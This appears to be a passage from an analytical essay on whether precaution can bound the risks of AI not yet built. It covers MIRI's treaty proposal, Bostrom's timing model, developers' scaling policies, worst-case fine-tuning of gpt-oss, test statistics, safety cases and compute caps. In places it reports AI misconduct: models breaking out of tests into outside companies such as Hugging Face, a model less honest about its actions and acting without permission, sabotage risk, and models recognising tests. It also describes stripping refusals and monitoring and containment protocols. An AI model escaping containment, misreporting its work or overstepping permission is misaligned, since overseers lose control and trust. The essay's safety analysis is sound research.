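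The philosopher Daniel Steel turned the complaint into a test he called consistency. As Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* summarises it, a version of the principle is usable only if it does not also forbid the precaution it recommends. A rule against any activity that somebody can imagine causing a catastrophe would forbid coal power because of climate change, but it would also forbid closing coal plants, because somebody can imagine blackouts that lead to riots and then war. Steel would raise the standard of evidence just far enough to remove the contradiction, for instance by requiring a scientifically plausible mechanism. Global warming meets that standard and the story about riots probably doesn't. If several precautions pass, his second requirement, efficiency, is to choose the least costly.

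A ban on advanced AI does not pass Steel's test automatically. If governments enforced it by attacking data centres in a nuclear-armed country, they would create a plausible route to a different catastrophe. Defenders of a ban have to show that governments could enforce it by safer means.

### Rocks from Mars

Precaution need not mean giving up the project. NASA and the European Space Agency planned to bring back rock and soil that the Perseverance rover has been collecting on Mars since 2021. Most scientists think the samples are very unlikely to contain anything alive, let alone dangerous, but nobody can describe the biology of an organism that has never been observed. NASA therefore planned to treat the samples as hazardous until tests showed otherwise.

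The engineers would seal the sample tubes inside several containers and sterilise or enclose any Martian dust on the outside, so that nothing that had touched Mars travelled home exposed. The capsule would land in the Utah desert and go to a laboratory with the strictest level of biological containment, the kind that handles Ebola. Scientists could take material out only after it passed a safety assessment or they had sterilised it. In 2012 a European Science Foundation panel recommended that the chance of releasing even one unsterilised particle should be below one in a million, counting particles down to a hundred-thousandth of a millimetre across, which is smaller than most viruses.

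The planners could not put a limit on how dangerous a Martian organism might be, so they limited its contact with Earth. Limiting contact works because the samples are small, a sealed container can hold them, and heat or radiation will destroy anything alive in them. But people still make mistakes. NASA quarantined the Apollo 11 astronauts when they returned from the Moon in 1969, but recovery workers had already opened the capsule's hatch in the Pacific.

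The planners also had a version of the cosmic-ray argument available. Asteroid impacts throw rock off Mars, and by some estimates about half a tonne of it lands on the Earth every year without apparent harm. A panel of the US National Research Council concluded in 2009 that this did not remove the need for containment. Meteorites that have spent ages in space are a poor guide to samples that engineers have protected from radiation and heat. Congress declined in January 2026 to fund the mission in its existing form, after years of rising costs.

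An AI developer copying this plan would need a container as reliable as the laboratory. Unlike a rock, a model can search for weaknesses in its container. The 2026 cases in which AI models broke into outside companies during tests show that developers do not yet have such a container.

### A ban until somebody shows that it is safe

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from powerful technology, published a statement on superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people at essentially all mental tasks. The signatories called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support. More than 100,000 people eventually signed, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the founders of modern AI.

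The statement follows the strict pattern, since the ban comes first and proponents have to justify lifting it. But the test for lifting it is agreement among scientists, and the statement sets no level of harm or probability for them to agree on. Scientists might reach a consensus based on a bad argument, or a few experts who refuse to accept any risk might prevent a consensus on a good one.

*Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, by Collman, Rogero and Brewer of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), makes a more detailed case. MIRI is a nonprofit that has long warned that superintelligence could kill everyone. The paper begins with a difference between AI and ordinary engineering. People who build a bridge know that its collapse would not kill a billion people, but the builders of the most advanced AI "don't know the bounds" they are working in.

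Collman and colleagues reviewed five AI companies' published safety policies, most of which date from early 2025. Each company listed the dangers it could foresee and described how it would test for them. Collman and colleagues object that a test shows only the least that a model can do, since a better prompt or further training may bring out more. These tests therefore can't provide the upper limit on a model's abilities that a bounding argument needs.

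The lists are also incomplete, and even a small gap may make a defence useless if an attacker finds it. Anthropic, for instance, acknowledged that highly persuasive models might be dangerous, but left persuasion out of its commitments because it was too poorly understood. Strict precaution would require including it for the same reason, since no one has shown a limit on the harm it could do.

Collman and colleagues defend precaution, but they ask the companies for an estimate of the total risk, including the risk from dangers nobody has listed, rather than a bound. They accept that parts of the estimate would be guesses, because they think a guess that others can challenge is better than an unstated assumption that the unlisted dangers are negligible. They expect an honest figure to be high enough to stop the work.

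In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, four other MIRI researchers (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) propose a treaty led by the United States and China. It would ban any training run of more than 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Smaller runs would need no permission, and people could keep using existing models.

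Scher and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous system, and they would rather set the cap too low than too high. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, four times the proposed limit. Because better training algorithms produce more capable models from the same amount of computing, the treaty would also prohibit research into them. Inspectors would monitor any collection of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 processors, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025.

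The treaty resembles a parameter envelope, except that Scher and colleagues set the limits without calculating the worst harm possible within them. They have no way to calculate it, so they rely on staying close to systems that people have already lived with. The scheme's value also depends on whether a cap on computing caps ability. Scher and colleagues acknowledge other drawbacks, including the loss of useful AI, some risk of authoritarian abuse, leaks of sensitive information during inspections and the end of America's lead. They also acknowledge that governments are not yet willing to sign.

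### What waiting would cost

Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares building superintelligence to a risky operation on a patient who will die without it, and rejects the comparison to Russian roulette. About 170,000 people die every day, and a superintelligence that served human interests might cure diseases and reverse ageing. On this view, waiting is not a safe option.

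His simplest model is a choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. Without it, people alive today have about 40 years left on average. With it, he supposes, everyone could keep the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives about 1,400 years. If *x* is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching increases life expectancy when

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any *x* below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the same calculation would allow a risk of up to 33%.

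This directly challenges Gardiner's second condition, since people would care about gaining 1,360 years of life. But it depends on adding up years of life without regard to who gets them. By the same arithmetic, it would be right to kill 97% of people tomorrow so that the other 3% could live for 1,400 years each, because 3% of 1,400 is 42. Most people would call that monstrous. Bostrom also counts only the interests of people already alive, and leaves the loss of all future generations to later work.

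Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, objects that nobody has asked the people who would bear the risk. In *Full speed ahead*, he argues that it is paternalistic to give people a chance of radically longer life at a 95% risk of killing everyone, on the theory that they would want it if they thought clearly. He does not want to give each person a veto, because that would block every large project. In an earlier paper, *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (2025), he calls instead for democratic consent from a well-informed electorate.

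Building later is also usually an option. In Bostrom's model, if safety improves over time and the initial risk is high, some delay is usually best, though in most cases less than ten years. By a rough count, a ten-year delay would mean about 620 million deaths, if superintelligence would have prevented them all. With eight billion people alive, the delay would still save more lives than were lost, on average, if it cut the chance of extinction by more than about eight percentage points. Strict precaution does not weigh the deaths from waiting against the reduction in risk, and that is its weakest point when the benefits are large. But this objection needs an answer only if the benefits are as realistic as the dangers. Gardiner's fourth condition, that the outcomes considered be realistic, applies to a cure for ageing too.

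### Rivals who do not stop

The value of 100 for waiting also assumed that nobody else would build the system. If a company waits while a rival builds the same system, the outcome is 0 for both. The worst outcome is then 0 whether the company builds or not, so maximin gives it no reason to hold back.

Broughel argues that a government ban restrains well-meaning developers and may hand the advantage to North Korea or to terrorists, and so increase the danger. Scher and colleagues agree that one country stopping alone would achieve little. They estimate that a Chinese company would catch up about six months into an American pause, and that even a halt by both countries would gain only a couple of years unless they enforced it elsewhere. The treaty they propose is meant to create the safe option that a lone company lacks. They think governments could verify compliance because advanced training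 needs thousands of expensive, specialised chips that few companies can make.

That advantage would shrink if researchers found ways to train powerful models on fewer chips, and a treaty meant to last decades gives them a long time to do so. A company that chooses not to build can reduce the risk even without a treaty. If two developers each have an independent 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance that at least one does is 19%, and it falls to 10% if one of them stops. The worst case is the same either way, so the benefit is visible only in an assessment that estimates probabilities.

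### Pascal's mugging

In a 2009 dialogue by Bostrom, an unarmed mugger asks the philosopher Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises an enormous reward the next day. Pascal doubts him, but the mugger can always name a reward large enough to outweigh the doubt. Broughel sees the same trick in arguments that the slightest reduction in the risk of extinction justifies any sacrifice. He would require evidence that the danger exists and that the remedy would work. In *Statement to the US Senate AI Insight Forum*, Hodan Omaar of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a technology think tank, compares fears about superintelligence with the black-hole fears about the Large Hadron Collider, and says that halting physics because of those fears would have been misguided.

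The collider is a poor example here, because physicists published a bound, based on the survival of white dwarfs, before the machine started. A defender of precaution can therefore accept the collider and ask AI developers for an equivalent bound.

Many AI researchers put the danger well above one in a billion. In a 2023 survey that Scher and colleagues cite, 38% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance that AI better than people at every task would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction. These figures are opinions, and defenders of precaution cannot call the probabilities unreliable and then rely on a precise 10%. They need only claim that the probability is not negligible, and expert opinion is some evidence for that. Broughel himself accepts strict controls where a harm is fairly likely, devastating and irreversible.

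Häggström concedes that some risks are too small to matter, such as the chance that crossing a street starts a chain of events that ends civilisation. He puts the tolerable level somewhere far above 10⁻³⁰ and the current risk in double-digit percentages, and says developers must show that the risk is small before release. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has said he would accept a 2% chance of extinction in exchange for the benefits of AI. If developers applied that limit to each new model separately, and each model really carried a 2% risk, extinction would be more likely than not after 35 releases. A tolerable level *L* for AI therefore has to cover the whole series of models that companies intend to build.

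## The case for building in steps and testing each system before release

Strict precaution would require a developer to wait until someone could show an upper bound on the possible harm. Most leading AI developers reply that no one needs to assess a distant system. They argue that if each new model is only a modest step beyond the last, and the developer tests it before relying on it, experience with the last model is a fair guide to the next. OpenAI, in *How we think about safety and alignment*, calls this "learning from iterative deployment rather than just theoretical principles".

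In the notation used earlier, the developer keeps *T* small. The set only has to contain models within one step of a model that people have already tested and used, not every system that anyone might build. Building in steps also reveals problems that no study on paper would find, while the systems are still fairly weak. It works only if each step is modest and the tests detect a danger before it can do irreversible harm.

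### Thresholds, warning signs and margins

The procedure starts with a list of abilities that would call for stronger protection. OpenAI lists an ability if the risk is plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what people can already do, and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy (*Our updated Preparedness Framework*, 2025). The list covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself. For each, OpenAI sets two capability thresholds. A model at the High threshold could amplify existing routes to severe harm, for instance by giving a novice real help in making a known biological weapon. A model at the Critical threshold could create new routes. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI may not release a High model until the company has sufficiently reduced the risk. A Critical model needs safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans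 to release it.

Testers look for warning signs that appear before a model can help novices build a working weapon, such as whether it can find the mistake in a laboratory procedure as reliably as experienced biologists can. No developer will test this directly by giving novices a model and seeing whether they succeed. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* reports that developers' policies all aim to draw out a model's full abilities, which testers call elicitation. The policies also provide for tests during training, before release and after it, and set conditions for halting if the safeguards are inadequate.

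The warning level has to be well below the dangerous level, because developers test only now and then and testers miss things. Suppose that a model becomes dangerous at a score of 80 on some test. Between one round of testing and the next, models have never gained more than 10 points, and users have never found more than 5 points that the testers missed. Write *D* for the dangerous score, *g* for the most that a model can gain between rounds and *e* for the most that testers can miss. The warning level *W* should then satisfy

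*W* ≤ *D* − *g* − *e*

which gives 65 here. A model that scores 64 might really deserve 69, and its successor might reach 79 by the next round, which is still just below 80. If progress speeds up and a round adds 20 points, the successor could reach 89 before anyone tests it, so the warning level should have been 55. The method therefore relies on a prediction, because somebody has to say how much the next step can add.

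Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, expressed the safety margin in effective computing power, which counts improvements in algorithms as well as extra chips. The company planned to test each time this had grown fourfold, using tests that would give warning while the danger was still a sixfold increase away. A model that passed would reach the next round with a factor of 1.5 to spare. Anthropic (2026), in its log of changes to the policy, reports that a 2024 review found that testers had not designed the tests in one area to establish the sixfold margin, and that their techniques could not predict it confidently anyway. They had relied on observation and rough predictions. Anthropic considered the risk minimal because abilities were then improving fairly smoothly with scale. That reasoning is less reassuring now that OpenAI's models have improved abruptly at hacking and mathematics.

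The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models, and a Code of Practice from July 2025 sets out how they can meet them. Developers that sign the Code agree to leave a safety margin when they decide what risk is acceptable. The margin has to allow for abilities that improve after the assessment, tests that don't bring out everything a model can do, and safeguards that people get round.

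The Code is weaker on assessment before training. The Act presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ operations. A developer has to notify the European Commission within two weeks of knowing that a model will pass this figure, which may be before training begins, and then needs a safety framework in place within weeks. The Code calls for quick tests at points the developer fixes in advance, such as when training reaches a certain amount of computing, and the developer also has to estimate when it will reach the next capability level. But the full assessment only has to be complete before the model goes on the market. OpenAI's process for complying with these rules covers the models it has released and, for some risks, models that only its staff use.

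### Stronger safeguards on suspicion

The May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed the company to release a model if the model's abilities were "sufficiently far away" from the policy's thresholds, or if the company had put stronger safeguards in place and checked that the model did not need even stronger ones.

Tests did not show that Claude Opus 4 could give novices serious help with biological weapons, but they could not clearly rule it out, as tests of every earlier Claude model had. Anthropic applied its stronger safeguards anyway, including filters that block dangerous answers and tighter protection of the model's weights. OpenAI made a similar decision in July about the biological abilities of ChatGPT Agent, which browses the web and carries out tasks for its user. By December, OpenAI was planning as though any new model could pose a high risk (Coulton 2025,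 *OpenAI*).

Under this rule, a model is treated as dangerous if its test results are inconclusive. The rule is easy to defend when the safeguards cause little inconvenience. If there is a 5% chance that a model could help someone cause an epidemic, a filter is worth having even if it occasionally frustrates a biology student.

Treating a model as High is a form of worst-case reasoning, but it assumes that the model is not Critical, and the developer still needs a test to rule out Critical. This approach also assumes that adequate safeguards exist.

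Ruling out dangerous capabilities has become harder since then. In February 2026 Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research, but acknowledged that such decisions now rested on assessments "more subjective than we would like". The company had already promised a sabotage risk report for every model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, so that safety would not depend only on the judgement about the threshold.

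### What the companies promise in late 2026

Anthropic rewrote its policy the same month. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, explain that the old one specified safeguards for each level of ability and included a commitment to pause. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July separates what the company plans to do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The industry-wide recommendations have four thresholds. Anthropic declines to commit to them unilaterally, arguing that if one careful developer stopped while others went on, the least careful would set the pace.

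| Threshold | What a developer should make a strong argument for |
|---|---|
| The model could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons | Individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using the model or stealing its weights |
| The model could replace the few experts able to develop new weapons of these kinds | The same, even for well-funded teams |
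| Organisations rely heavily on the AI system, and it could plausibly sabotage their work | The system will not carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe substantially more likely |
| The model could automate, or dramatically speed up, research in fields such as AI | No user, insider or thief will become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe, and the model is unlikely to cause one by itself |

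The policy does not say which tests would show that a model had reached a threshold, because Anthropic thinks nobody can yet specify them in detail. thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, concludes that the design depends on trust, since Anthropic judges its own arguments and can change the policy at any time. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by someone who helped develop the original idea in 2023, explains that the early policies were meant to make companies work hard on certain protections by barring them from training their next model until those protections were in place. Anthropic now publishes a roadmap of safety goals and grades itself on them instead, which puts less pressure on it than a rule that stops training.

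Anthropic counts its threshold for AI research as met if it observes *or expects* AI to double the rate of progress. Doubling means two years' progress in one, so if models would normally become the equivalent of 9 times larger in a year, they would become 81 times larger. On 10 November 2026, in an amended filing for its planned sale of shares, Anthropic counted the threshold as met, but only because of its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. It had not identified any current model as having crossed it, and UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold* describes the filing as a warning that the company may soon get there. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Ajeya Cotra of METR, which had studied the company's internal data, thought the threshold already looked crossed.

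Anthropic's declaration is a rare case of a developer applying a threshold to models it has not built. The evidence was a forecast, which is a better reason to add protections than to go without them. If Anthropic is wrong about the coming acceleration, it will have taken precautions early, whereas wrongly forecasting slow progress would leave it without them. The company admitted in the same filing that it had not always recognised acceleration promptly.

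In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported preliminary evidence that Astra, a model the company had not yet released, might have reached the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. OpenAI tightened the isolation of its research computers and extended its monitoring to every use of Astra that involved tools. Its monitors aim to raise an alert within 30 minutes, and if staff cannot show within another 30 that it is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity. The monitoring adds about 20% to the cost of the computing it covers, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). OpenAI also applied the method of small steps before training, keeping its largest planned run on hold while it did smaller ones and studied the results.

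Building in steps lets developers test each system against the previous one, and these tests sometimes stop a release. In the autumn OpenAI dropped GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests compared it with GPT-6 Astra. The newer model was less honest with users about what it had done and more often pressed on with a task without asking permission, according to reporting quoted by thezvi in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*.

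That July, OpenAI found that limited use by its own staff exposed failures in a new model that the tests before deployment had missed. The company paused internal use, rebuilt its safeguards and turned the incidents into new tests. OpenAI regards this as support for releasing models gradually. The episode does support using a model on a small scale before a large one, but it also shows that the tests were not enough by themselves. A company can learn this way only from failures small enough to survive. In the same month, an OpenAI model broke out of a test and into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and OpenAI concluded that it could not rely on isolation alone to contain a capable model.

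### Making a model as dangerous as possible

A developer that publishes a model's weights cannot take them back, and anyone can then train the model further. Before OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss in August 2025, its researchers tried to find out how dangerous someone else could make the model.

Companies that publish model weights usually report how often the model refuses harmful requests. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) point out in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that these refusal rates describe only the released version. They trained one copy of gpt-oss to stop refusing, and others to score as high as possible on biology and hacking tests. They assumed an attacker with technical skill and millions of dollars to spend on computing, but without the means to build such a model from scratch.

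The researchers compared the results with those of o3, an OpenAI model that the company kept on its own servers and had judged to be below the High threshold. They also compared them with the results of three Chinese models whose weights were already public: DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking.

In OpenAI's own biology tests, the altered gpt-oss scored one point higher than o3 on one test and lower on the rest. It was generally the most capable open model, though often by a small margin. In further tests by SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, it scored about as well as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1. The extra training made little difference to hacking ability, and o3 matched or beat every version. In simulated computer networks, none of the models completed an attack without hints.

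Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological help available from open models but would not substantially advance what the best models could do. This conclusion contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights.

The researchers tried to build the worst member of *T* and measure it, whereas most testers measure only the member that the company intends to release. This is closer to a bounding analysis than anything else in current practice, but it gives an estimate of the worst case, not an upper bound. The researchers used small training sets and gave the model simple tools, and they warned that they might not have reached its full potential. Attackers can also use methods invented after August 2025, for as long as copies of the model exist.

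The comparison with o3 depends on OpenAI having been right that o3 was below its High threshold. It had treated ChatGPT Agent as High in biology a month earlier, so its strongest models were already close to that threshold or past it. The comparison with the Chinese models probably overstated the added danger, because Wallace and colleagues did not train those models for harm and so underestimated the worst they could do.

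Danger can also grow large under a rule that lets a developer release any model only slightly more dangerous than existing ones. Suppose each release is 5% more dangerous than the most dangerous open model before it. After 50 releases, the danger is more than 11 times what it was at the start. Wallace and colleagues therefore recommend assessing absolute risk as well.

### How much a clean record proves

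Suppose testers want to show that a model rarely does something forbidden, such as deleting a user's files without permission. If they see no failure in *n* independent trials, they can say with 95% confidence that the chance of failure in each trial is below about 3/*n*. Physicists can apply the same rule to harmless cosmic-ray collisions.

| Trials without a failure | Failure rate they support |
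|---|---|
| 30 | Below 1 in 10 |
| 300 | Below 1 in 100 |
| 3,000 | Below 1 in 1,000 |
| 30,000 | Below 1 in 10,000 |

A single failure raises the number of trials needed to support a failure rate below 1 in 10,000 to about 47,000. Even that rate may be too high for a popular product, because a model that receives 100 million requests a day would fail 10,000 times a day. For an irreversible failure, the tolerable rate might be one in a billion, which would take three billion trials without a failure to support.

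The result applies only to the system tested. More training, new tools or different instructions can change *p*, and then the old trials no longer count as trials of the same system.

If a model passes 30,000 independent trials without a failure, testers can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 1 in 10,000, but only under the conditions of the test. Suppose that 1% of real requests are of a kind the testers never thought of, and the model fails on one in ten of those. Its true failure rate is then at least 1 in 1,000, ten times that limit. Testers also often write a few dozen scenarios and run each many times with small changes, so the trials are not fully independent. If there are 30 scenarios, and the model always passes or always fails each one, 30,000 runs provide no more evidence than 30 would. Attackers don't pick requests at random, so if one prompt in a million defeats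 the safeguards, it may be the only one they use. Models also increasingly recognise when they are being tested, so good behaviour in a test may not carry over to real use.

Developers can make test conditions more realistic. In June 2026 OpenAI described a method that uses 1.3 million real, anonymized conversations with its earlier models to predict how a new model will behave after launch. The median error in its predicted rates was a factor of 1.5, according to AI Brief (2026). If the method predicted 20 incidents in 100,000 conversations, the real figure would typically be between 13 and 30. This is useful for common faults, but even 1.3 million conversations without a failure would support only the conclusion that the failure rate is below about 1 in 430,000. They also provide little evidence about uses that people have not yet tried.

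### Can a test show that a model is unable to do something?

Collman and colleagues objected that a test shows only a lower bound on what a model can do, so it cannot supply the upper bound that a safety decision needs. In *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, thezvi argues that no team, however skilled, will bring out as much of a model's capabilities as the whole internet will after release.

In a 2024 review, Anthropic found that some of its tests had left out basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. The company thought it was unlikely to have missed much. But both techniques were already well known, and testers can only guess how much margin to leave for techniques nobody has discovered.

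Testers can try harder to draw out a model's dangerous abilities by removing its refusals, training it on the dangerous task, giving it better tools and allowing it many attempts, as the gpt-oss researchers did. If the model still fails, ordinary users are unlikely to succeed. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), from the Chinese safety organisation Concordia AI and the developer Z.AI, calls for such worst-case tests before anyone publishes the weights of a model near the frontier. It says that ordinary tests give only a lower bound on the worst behaviour, while tests on deliberately altered models give tighter upper bounds. However, these tests show only the most that one team achieved, so they give an upper bound only for less capable teams using the same methods.

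Another reply is to leave a margin for what the testers missed. Tse and colleagues would set lower thresholds for open models than for closed ones, because anybody can alter an open model and its developer cannot monitor or withdraw it. A capable attacker could also remove the safeguards and pass the altered model on to people with no skill. The size of the margin is a judgement, though. If past testers missed up to 5 points, an allowance of 10 looks safe, but a new technique could still add 30.

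Developers increasingly turn to safety cases, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety cases come from industries where accidents can kill many people. Britain began requiring them for offshore oil platforms after the fire on Piper Alpha killed 167 people in 1988. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes them for AI developers, who would have to explain why a system is safe enough to develop as well as to deploy.

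A safety case starts with a claim, such as "releasing this model will not significantly help novices to make a biological weapon". The developer then breaks it into smaller claims that evidence can support. The developer might argue that the model cannot give this help, citing its scores after strong elicitation and the margin below the warning level. Or the developer might concede that the model can help but argue that filters prevent it, citing the experts who tried and failed to get past them. Either argument will contain an assumption that tests cannot prove, for example that nobody will soon find a much better way of prompting the model. Writing the assumption down lets critics challenge it. A safety case also lets the developer combine several kinds of evidence, so the model's failure on a single test does not have to prove that it lacks the ability.

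On 28 September 2026 OpenAI set out guidelines for safety cases in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. The company thinks developers should have to produce these structured safety documents before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for its actions. The documents should explain how the developer is training the model to behave and how it contains and monitors the model. The guidelines do not cover the use of the finished model, according to The Indian Express's *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*.

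A Chinese news report, 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, describes the review. After the training team writes its case, another staff member writes a dissenting report that looks for weaknesses in it and gives an independent view of the risk, and the team has to respond. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, any one of whom can veto the run. If a problem that could invalidate the case is found later, such as a new security flaw, the company has to be ready to pause every run that relies on it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that by November the company had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model could move from research to staff use, and again before public release.

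OpenAI calls safety cases as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power an "aspirational north star", because each new level of AI ability brings unprecedented complexity. Safety cases can fail even in aviation. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, killing all 14 people on board. Its safety case had not dealt with the danger of fuel leaking near a hot pipe. An official review found that the people who prepared the case had treated it as paperwork because they assumed that an aircraft with more than thirty years of service must be safe.

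The dissenting report is a sensible defence against that kind of complacency. But the dissenter and the executives who hold the vetoes all work for the company, and a veto costs it money and delays its work. In Rochdale, the planning authority that set the conditions was separate from the developers, and opponents who thought the authority too lenient could take it to court.

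## Whether anything measurable limits what an unbuilt AI could do

The five positions differ on whether any measurable property of an AI system limits the harm it could do, as the volume of a storage tank limits the size of a spill. If a number that the developer fixes before training set such a limit, an assessor could study the worst system that number allows, as planners do for a wind farm. Without such a number, the remaining options are to estimate probabilities, proceed in small tested steps, or not build the system.

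People have proposed four possible limits on what an unbuilt AI could do: the computing power used to train it, the size of the step from the last model, the lack of some ability that a catastrophe would require, and the constraints that access and physics place on any system. To serve as a cap, a limit must be something people can measure or enforce before the system exists, and there must be some level below which it rules out serious harm.

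### Training compute

Lawmakers like to use training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model, because developers have to plan it in advance and inspectors can roughly check it by counting chips. The EU's AI Act sets a threshold of 10²⁵ operations. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act set theirs at 10²⁶, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). All three laws allow larger runs and use the threshold to identify models that deserve attention, whereas the treaty that MIRI's researchers drafted would ban runs above 10²⁴.

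As Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, pointed out, such laws assume that developers get better models by scaling up pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. By then companies were already turning to other methods, such as letting a model reason at length before it answers. GPT-5 used less pretraining compute than the model before it, according to an estimate in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*

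The strongest evidence against compute as a cap came on 4 December 2026, when Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year had taken fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. He also thought that a developer could perhaps stay at the frontier without exceeding 10²⁶ in a single run, as 凤凰网 reports. LessWrong user backslashN (2026) notes in *backslashN's Shortform* that the figure includes the later stages of training as well as pretraining. Another user replied that "most" leaves room for the largest models to have used more.

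Anthropic could do this because its methods had improved. Ho and colleagues (2025) estimated in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* that efficiency improves about sixfold a year, so a developer can reach the same ability with a sixth of the compute a year later. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, explains that such estimates can be made by comparing models' abilities with the compute that went into them and working out how much of each gain came from extra compute and how much from better software. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, a developer limited to *C* operations could, after *t* years, reach an ability that takes *C* × 6ᵗ operations today.

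| Years after the law sets the cap | What 10²⁶ operations buy, in today's operations |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ |
| 1 | 6 × 10²⁶ |
| 2 | 3.6 × 10²⁷ |
| 3 | 2.2 × 10²⁸ |

Lowering the cap gives less extra time than it seems to. In about 15 months, developers limited to 10²⁵ operations could do what takes 10²⁶ today, and with a cap of 10²⁴ they could do it in about two and a half years. A regulator could instead divide the cap by six every year, but after two years a cap of 10²⁶ would fall to 2.8 × 10²⁴, less than it took to train DeepSeek-R1. At that level, inspectors would have to watch many more companies and much smaller collections of chips.

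Since June 2026, Anthropic has asked for the legal training-compute threshold to be lowered from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ FLOPs, although it expects the change to affect it more than most of its rivals. Co-founder Sam McCandlish said that relying on the 10²⁶ threshold had left the break-in at Hugging Face outside regulation, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*.

It is also hard to argue that 10²⁶ operations are too few for a system as able as a person. In 2020 Joe Carlsmith, a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, judged that 10¹⁵ operations a second are probably enough to match the human brain, given the right software, though the true figure could easily be a hundred times higher or lower. Thirty years is about 10⁹ seconds, so on this estimate a person's brain performs roughly 10²⁴ operations by age 30. Evolution had shaped the brain before the person began learning,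 and nobody knows how to write software that learns as efficiently, but a worst-case assessment has to allow for someone working it out.

A compute limit can slow developers, and a limit on all of a company's chips would probably do so more effectively than a limit on one run. Kaplan calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because developers need it for experiments, generating training data and reinforcement learning. But an assessor cannot tell from a compute limit's effect on research how much harm a system below the limit could do.

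### The step from the last model

A developer that builds in steps does not need an absolute cap if it knows the most that one step can add. This maximum is the *g* in the rule for setting a warning level below a dangerous score.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the pace of progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled since the period from March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR's staff had about 11 weeks of access to Anthropic's internal data, including scores for unreleased models, and interviewed employees. They thought AI's own help with the research probably caused most of the speed-up. They saw no bottleneck that would stop it from going further, as thezvi reports. If a model used to gain 10 points between rounds of testing, that gain, *g*, is now between 13 and 30, and a cautious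 developer would have to plan for 30.

Experienced forecasters had expected less. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher on AI risk, had predicted a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year, according to thezvi. Anthropic had published an estimate of at least 1.5 times six weeks before METR's report. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that McCandlish agreed with many of METR's conclusions and stressed its finding that AI could not yet make the most important contributions to training on its own.

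Outsiders cannot check the result because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid speeding up other developers. METR also says that much of what it saw had several plausible readings. Outsiders who extrapolate from released models start too low. In November 2026 Anthropic's best internal model scored 186.3 on the company's combined index of abilities, and its best released model scored 179.4. That 6.9-point gap is larger than the 4.7 points between two earlier releases, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 (scores from 凤凰网).

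A faster pace would be manageable if the gains came smoothly, and some evidence suggests that they do. The best score on Epoch AI's index of 37 benchmarks rose steadily for two years, then rose steadily at a rate about 90% faster from April 2024. The change roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, so an extrapolation can hold for years and then fail when somebody finds a new method.

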